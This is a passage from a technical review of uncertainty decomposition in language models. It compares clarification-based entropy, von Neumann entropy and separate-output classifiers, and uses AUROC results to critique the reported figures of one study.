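This is the ensemble formula with the aleatoric and epistemic labels swapped. In an ensemble, different models answer the same question, and their disagreement counts as epistemic. Here one model answers different versions of the question, so disagreement among its answers counts as aleatoric, and the entropy that remains after clarification counts as epistemic. Treating the remaining entropy as epistemic assumes that unclear input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

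The table applies the method to four cases. In the first and last, the question has two equally likely readings with different right answers.

| Question and model | True AU | True EU | Estimated AU | Estimated EU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two readings; the model knows both answers | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One hormone is right; the model gives three hormones 1/3 each | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Three drugs are right; the model matches 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
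| Two readings; the model gives both the same wrong answer | 0.69 | High | 0 | 0 |

The method gives the correct result in the first two cases. In the third, the question is already clear, so the method wrongly counts all the variation among suitable drugs as epistemic uncertainty, and no improvement in the clarifications would fix this.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the clarifications but replaces Shannon entropy with von Neumann entropy, which allows for degrees of similarity between answers. It calculates the entropy from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities. For two equally likely answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 for unrelated answers, zero for identical ones and 0.33 for a similarity of 0.8. This compares answers more sensitively, but three different drugs that are all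 correct would still look like three competing guesses.

The last case in the table is an example of what Nahum and colleagues call epistemic leakage, where the model's lack of knowledge distorts the estimate of ambiguity. They prove that the estimate is zero whenever a model answers every reading the same way, however many readings there are. Conversely, if the model reacts differently to two wordings of the same clarification, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty is above zero even when the question has a single reading.

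Their alternative estimates ambiguity without using the answers. A language model generates clarifications of the question, groups those with the same meaning and, in one version, estimates how likely each reading is. The estimate of ambiguity is the entropy over these readings. This can detect ambiguity even when different readings have the same answer. For instance, "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to height measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip, and both readings may lead to the same building.

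The method detected ambiguous questions with an average AUROC of 0.63 across three sets of questions, about general knowledge, images and databases. Methods that use answers averaged 0.61, and the method produced 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens than they did. Chance is 0.5, so neither approach detects ambiguous questions reliably, and a system that subtracted such an estimate from the entropy would often subtract the wrong amount.

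Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude clear questions with several right answers. Those questions may matter more for uncertainty scores, because Yang and colleagues found that unclear wording affected the scores less than having several right answers did. Clarification is still useful because a system can use it to decide what to ask the user, but it does not address most of the MAQA\* problem.

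### Separate outputs for the two uncertainties

A model can also learn to estimate ambiguity directly if its training data include labels for it. Mukherjee and colleagues add two outputs to a classifier, one for each kind of uncertainty. They train the aleatoric output to match the entropy of the annotators' labels. If three of five annotators call a restaurant's food good and two can't tell, the target is 0.67. They train the epistemic output to match the size of the classifier's errors on the training examples.

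The two outputs share no trainable parameters. The network that encodes the text stays fixed, and training pushes the outputs to use different directions in its representation. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that neither output's training signal then affects the other. They add that this doesn't make either output a correct measure of uncertainty, which has to be tested experimentally. In their main configuration, they also penalize any correlation between the two outputs.

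On MAQA\*, they measured how well the epistemic output detects wrong predictions at three levels of ambiguity.

| AUROC for errors on MAQA\* | Low ambiguity | Medium | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate outputs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The advantage is small for nearly unambiguous questions and much larger for highly ambiguous ones, as we would expect if the method had learned to allow for ambiguity. The new score still falls by 0.11, half as much as semantic entropy's.

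This result warrants caution. Mukherjee and colleagues say that every baseline used the same fixed encoder, DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model that turns text into numbers and doesn't write answers. It is therefore unclear how they computed semantic entropy, which needs sampled answers. The target was also whether a prediction was wrong, not how far it diverged from p\*.

Separating the outputs seems to make the aleatoric estimate less accurate. In the main configuration on MAQA\*, the aleatoric output had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true ambiguity and 0.07 with the epistemic output. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the separate directions and the penalty, these correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.85. They correctly conclude that the design is responsible for the separation. But the two uncertainties can be related, as de Jong and colleagues pointed out about image classifiers,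 and a penalty that pushes their correlation to zero will then make at least one estimate worse.

On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, the epistemic output's correlation with errors was 0.35 in the main results and 0.02 in a run without the penalty. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 82 to 59 per cent.

Some of the reported details conflict. The paper presents the text-based ambiguity of MAQA\* as an independent check on the aleatoric output, but according to a table of settings, the output was trained on it. An analysis that sorts MAQA\* questions into four groups includes 500 questions, but the dataset has only 468. The overall AUROC is 0.74 in one table and 0.76 in another. In the second table, every method's overall figure is the same as its figure for low ambiguity. These conflicts are a good reason to want a replication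 before relying on the exact numbers, though they don't show that the gain under high ambiguity is an error.

The training labels are the main practical limit. Estimating the entropy of p\* for a training question requires several annotators or a search through a large collection of text, much as pair prediction requires repeated answers. Without a penalty, the aleatoric output did not track disagreement at all on GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled with 28 emotions, even with several annotators. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of disagreement recorded for each emotion. Free-text questions have many more possible answers than GoEmotions has labels, and usually only one recorded answer each.
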